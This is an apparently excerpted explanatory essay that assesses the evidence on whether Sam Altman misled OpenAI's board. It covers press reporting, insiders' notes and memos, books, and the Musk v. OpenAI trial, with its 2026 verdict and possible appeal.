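Farrow's reporting shows how little repetition can prove. Prominent executives told him lurid stories about Altman's private life as if they were common knowledge. He investigated the stories for months and found no evidence for them. He said that Musk's intermediaries, some of them paid by Musk, were circulating dossiers that did not hold up when he checked them. Musk declined to be interviewed. The charge of lying has better support, because many sources described their own dealings with Altman and some had documents.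 But a source who knew only Altman's reputation added no evidence for that charge.

### What the replies added

Asking the people involved for a reply can turn an allegation into an agreed fact. The New Yorker reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that when Altman became chief executive he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. The board was alarmed when it later found out. The other directors arguably needed to know, since removing him was meant to be their decision. All three men confirmed the pact, and because they had the most reason to deny it, this is among the better-supported allegations in the article. Brockman did call the pact informal and "purely altruistic", and Altman disputed how the article characterised it, saying he took the job only because others asked him to.

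A reply can also give investigators something new to check. When the reporters asked who had heard WilmerHale's findings, which the firm delivered orally, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow told The Verge that the statement appears to be untrue, but that Altman might have been misinformed. Investigators could establish whether Altman was wrong by asking the directors who joined later if they were briefed, but showing that he lied would also require evidence of what he had been told.

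Paul Graham's reply shows how a few missing words can change the meaning of a quotation. The article said that Graham had told colleagues at Y Combinator that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) presents this alongside what Graham wrote after publication. He remembered telling a partner that Altman had said all the partners were happy, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. These may be two memories of the same conversation, and only a note from the time could show which is more accurate.

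The article cited some documents about Altman's departure from Y Combinator. A 2019 blog post announced that he was becoming the firm's chairman, and someone edited it months later to say that he had no formal position. A regulatory filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he didn't learn until much later. These documents suggest a muddled exit, but they don't explain why he left. Daring Fireball points out that Graham insisted nobody removed Altman but did not call him honest. This omission is weak evidence about Altman's honesty, since Graham was correcting a story about his own actions.

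Thezvi thought the article mostly fair, but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. One anecdote fits that description. Altman apparently claimed in an office to be a champion table tennis player, then played badly. He says the claim was probably a joke. But Farrow also says he left out some material, even where it was true, when Altman persuaded him that it would be sensational.

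### Amodei's notes and the two page counts

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020. His private notes from that time record the dispute over Microsoft's merger clause and the accusation that he and his sister were plotting a coup. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* quotes his conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

Amodei's notes are useful mainly because they don't depend on Mira Murati, who supplied most of the material in Sutskever's memo. Amodei wrote about his own dealings with Altman, and he left OpenAI three years before Sutskever wrote the memo. The New Yorker reports that he and Sutskever were never close. If both men separately concluded that Altman was untrustworthy, that supports the claim of a pattern but doesn't confirm any particular item in the memo.

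The notes still give only one side of a quarrel. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, so he may have been describing a man who was blocking what he wanted. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which benefits if OpenAI's chief executive looks bad. That could have affected which notes reached the reporters, but not what he had written years before.

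The New Yorker says that Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, but lawyers at his deposition questioned him about a 52-page memo. The most likely explanation is that he wrote two memos. The 52 pages concerned Altman, and thezvi says the 70 concerned both Altman and Brockman, which would leave about 18 for the memo on Brockman. The reporters may also have counted attachments differently. Musk's lawyers obtained both memos, so they could settle this by counting the pages. The two figures almost certainly describe overlapping material rather than separate bodies of evidence.

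### The books and the OpenAI Files

Two books about OpenAI came out in May 2025. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* is the source of much of what the public knows about the directors' reasons for firing Sam Altman, and Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* called the book's account the most thorough yet. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* covers the company more broadly, including its effects on workers and the environment. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes Hao as one of the few journalists to get inside access to OpenAI. A month later, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of material from court papers, news reports and insiders.

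| Work | New on candour | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey's *The Optimist* | Only one of three GPT-4 features had approval; the remark Altman allegedly attributed to McCauley; Murati's part in supplying evidence | Toner's complaints about ChatGPT's launch and the Startup Fund |
| Hao's *Empire of AI* | What Murati and Sutskever said about Altman in 2023; how the Amodeis described his tactics | That both executives had raised doubts about him |
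| The OpenAI Files | Little, since the groups mainly gathered existing material | Most of the contents |
| The New Yorker | Amodei's notes; the resignation pact; the lack of a written WilmerHale report | Most of the episodes behind the dismissal, and the memo's main accusation, which Sutskever's deposition had revealed in 2025 |

A quotation that appears in several places can easily be mistaken for several pieces of evidence. In The Atlantic, Hao quoted Sutskever as saying that Altman wasn't "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Fortune (2025) repeated this in its article on the OpenAI Files, and Marantz used nearly the same words on the radio in 2026. All three are reports of a single remark, which expresses a judgement of Altman but doesn't describe anything he did.

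Fortune, citing Hao's book, also reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Nobody can check such descriptions against a record, so Hagey's less dramatic detail about the three features is more useful to an investigator.

### What a lawsuit can compel

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including private messages, and can question witnesses under oath before the trial. Witnesses who would refuse to talk to a reporter have to answer these questions, and lying under oath about something important is a crime.

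Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced much of the public evidence about Altman's candour. It brought out Altman's email to the board about releasing a model and Murati's written complaints, both from autumn 2022, as well as Sutskever's admission that he hadn't checked what Murati told him. That admission helped Altman, and a plaintiff can't prevent such evidence from emerging once the other side can ask questions.

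Altman also confirmed in court that he has an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government reported. He had repeatedly said that he held no direct stake. This bears on Toner's complaint that he presented himself to the board as having "no financial interest in the company". If he said this while he held the indirect stake, it was inaccurate, though directors might reasonably not have cared if the stake was tiny.

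But lawyers choose evidence that helps their side win. Musk's team had no reason to play jurors a clip of a colleague praising Altman's honesty. A lawyer's question can also contain a mistake that reporters then repeat in headlines.

### How each side attacked the other's credibility

The three-week trial ran from late April to mid-May 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all testified about Altman's honesty. In cross-examination, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman answered, according to Bloomberg Government. The exchange is evidence only that people made these accusations, not that they were true.

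OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. He had launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. He had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in its early days but gave roughly $38 million. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk wanted complete control of a planned for-profit subsidiary. According to Altman, when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children. OPB reported that Musk was sometimes combative on the stand and told OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, that his questions were "designed to trick me".

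Musk had a lot to gain from his lawsuit against OpenAI. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the company's new structure undone, and he asked for $150 billion, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The money would have gone to charity, but his company xAI would have benefited if its rival had lost its leaders.

Musk's interest is a good reason to distrust his own account of OpenAI's early years. Even Thezvi, who thinks Altman lies a lot, finds Altman's version of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's. But Musk's interest does little to discredit the other witnesses. Sutskever wrote his memo before Musk sued, and Murati now runs an AI company that competes with both Musk's and OpenAI.

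### Altman's answers

At the trial, Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, said he had not been trying to deceive the board, and disagreed with the witnesses who portrayed him as dishonest. He also admitted to lying occasionally.

Altman gave The New Yorker more of an explanation. Farrow told The Verge that Altman didn't claim the complaints were baseless, but attributed them to a wish to please people and an aversion to conflict. Altman said this had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career, and that he had to some extent moved past it. He also thought the same trait had helped OpenAI grow, because it let him bring different groups together.

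Days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He responded to both in a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary" and said he had underestimated the power of words. He said he was proud of refusing Musk control of OpenAI, but not of being conflict-averse, which he said had caused great pain for him and the company, or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He described himself as a flawed person in an exceptionally complex situation who was trying to improve each year, and apologised to people he had hurt.

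Altman was conceding bad management there, but he didn't say that he had misled anyone. He also doesn't identify an error in the article in the passages that TheWrap quotes, though it would be unreasonable to expect a point-by-point rebuttal from someone whose home had been attacked that morning. Dislike of conflict may explain contradictory promises to colleagues. It is a weaker explanation for why he would tell directors that a safety panel had approved three features when it had approved one, although that could also spare him an argument.

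Most of the detailed evidence about Altman dates from before his dismissal, so it does little to show whether he has changed since. One prominent investor who had supported his return told the reporters that Altman had not been "taken out behind the woodshed" as much as he needed. His recent statement about the WilmerHale briefings would count against him if it was false, but it is a single statement, and he qualified it with "believed".

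OpenAI argued at the trial that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company. After the verdict, Savitt called the case an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). These arguments address Musk's claims but not the complaints of the directors Toner and McCauley, who hadn't sued. OpenAI has mostly relied on WilmerHale's review to answer those complaints.

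### What the court decided on 18 May 2026

After about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that jurors first had to decide whether each claim was out of time and, if it was, had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The jury was only advisory, because a judge decides claims of this kind. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. She formally adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May.

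The court found Altman and OpenAI "not liable", as some news reports said, but only because the claims were filed too late. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman or anyone else had lied.

The lawsuit also concerned earlier events than the directors' complaints did. According to IBTimes Australia, the deadlines were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk came before them. Altman's alleged false statement about the three approvals dates from late 2022, and ChatGPT launched in November of that year. The lawsuit was about what OpenAI's founders owed to Musk and to the charity's purpose, so even if Musk had sued in time and won, the verdict might not have settled whether Altman misled his board.

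### The appeal

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). A party usually can't appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and the judge had split this case into two phases. On 19 May his lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase, which would let him appeal at once. As of 10 August 2026, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq.

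Musk would have difficulty winning an appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Goldman reported. If he won, the most likely result would be further proceedings in which he would still have to prove his claims.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a different case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, so headlines saying that Musk's company has appealed can mislead. Musk's companies are still suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones, though they dropped their claims against Apple in September. OpenAI denies wrongdoing in that case and accuses Musk of a campaign of lawsuits, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026).

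The second phase of the original case mostly concerns competition law and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI. It also includes a false advertising claim, so a court may still have to decide whether some of OpenAI's public statements were true, though these would be statements to the market, not to directors. In June the judge said she doubted the remaining claims, given the fierce competition in AI. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. If the parties settle, the public will probably see no more documents from the case.

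### Why OpenAI's file is the thickest

The public can read OpenAI's internal messages largely because one of its founders fell out with the others and could afford to sue. No founder of Anthropic or Google DeepMind has taken a similar case to trial, so nobody has questioned those companies' executives under oath about what they told their boards.

Having few damaging messages made public is not evidence that a lab is candid, because the number depends partly on how the messages are obtained. Suppose two labs each have 20 messages in which managers agree to keep something from the board. If a lawsuit makes ten of the first lab's messages public and journalists obtain only one of the second's, the public sees more evidence against the first lab, although both behaved in the same way.

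Investigators may also find little evidence because a company has kept few records. For years Google let many of its employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours, even while it was facing lawsuits. In a 2023 case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato told jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google. That case was about Google's app store and isn't evidence about Google DeepMind, but an investigator who found few awkward messages at DeepMind would need to ask how long the company keeps them before drawing conclusions.

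Farrow pointed out to The Verge that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors could use Delaware law to demand the records behind WilmerHale's review. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so its shareholders can ask to inspect its records under the same law if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing.
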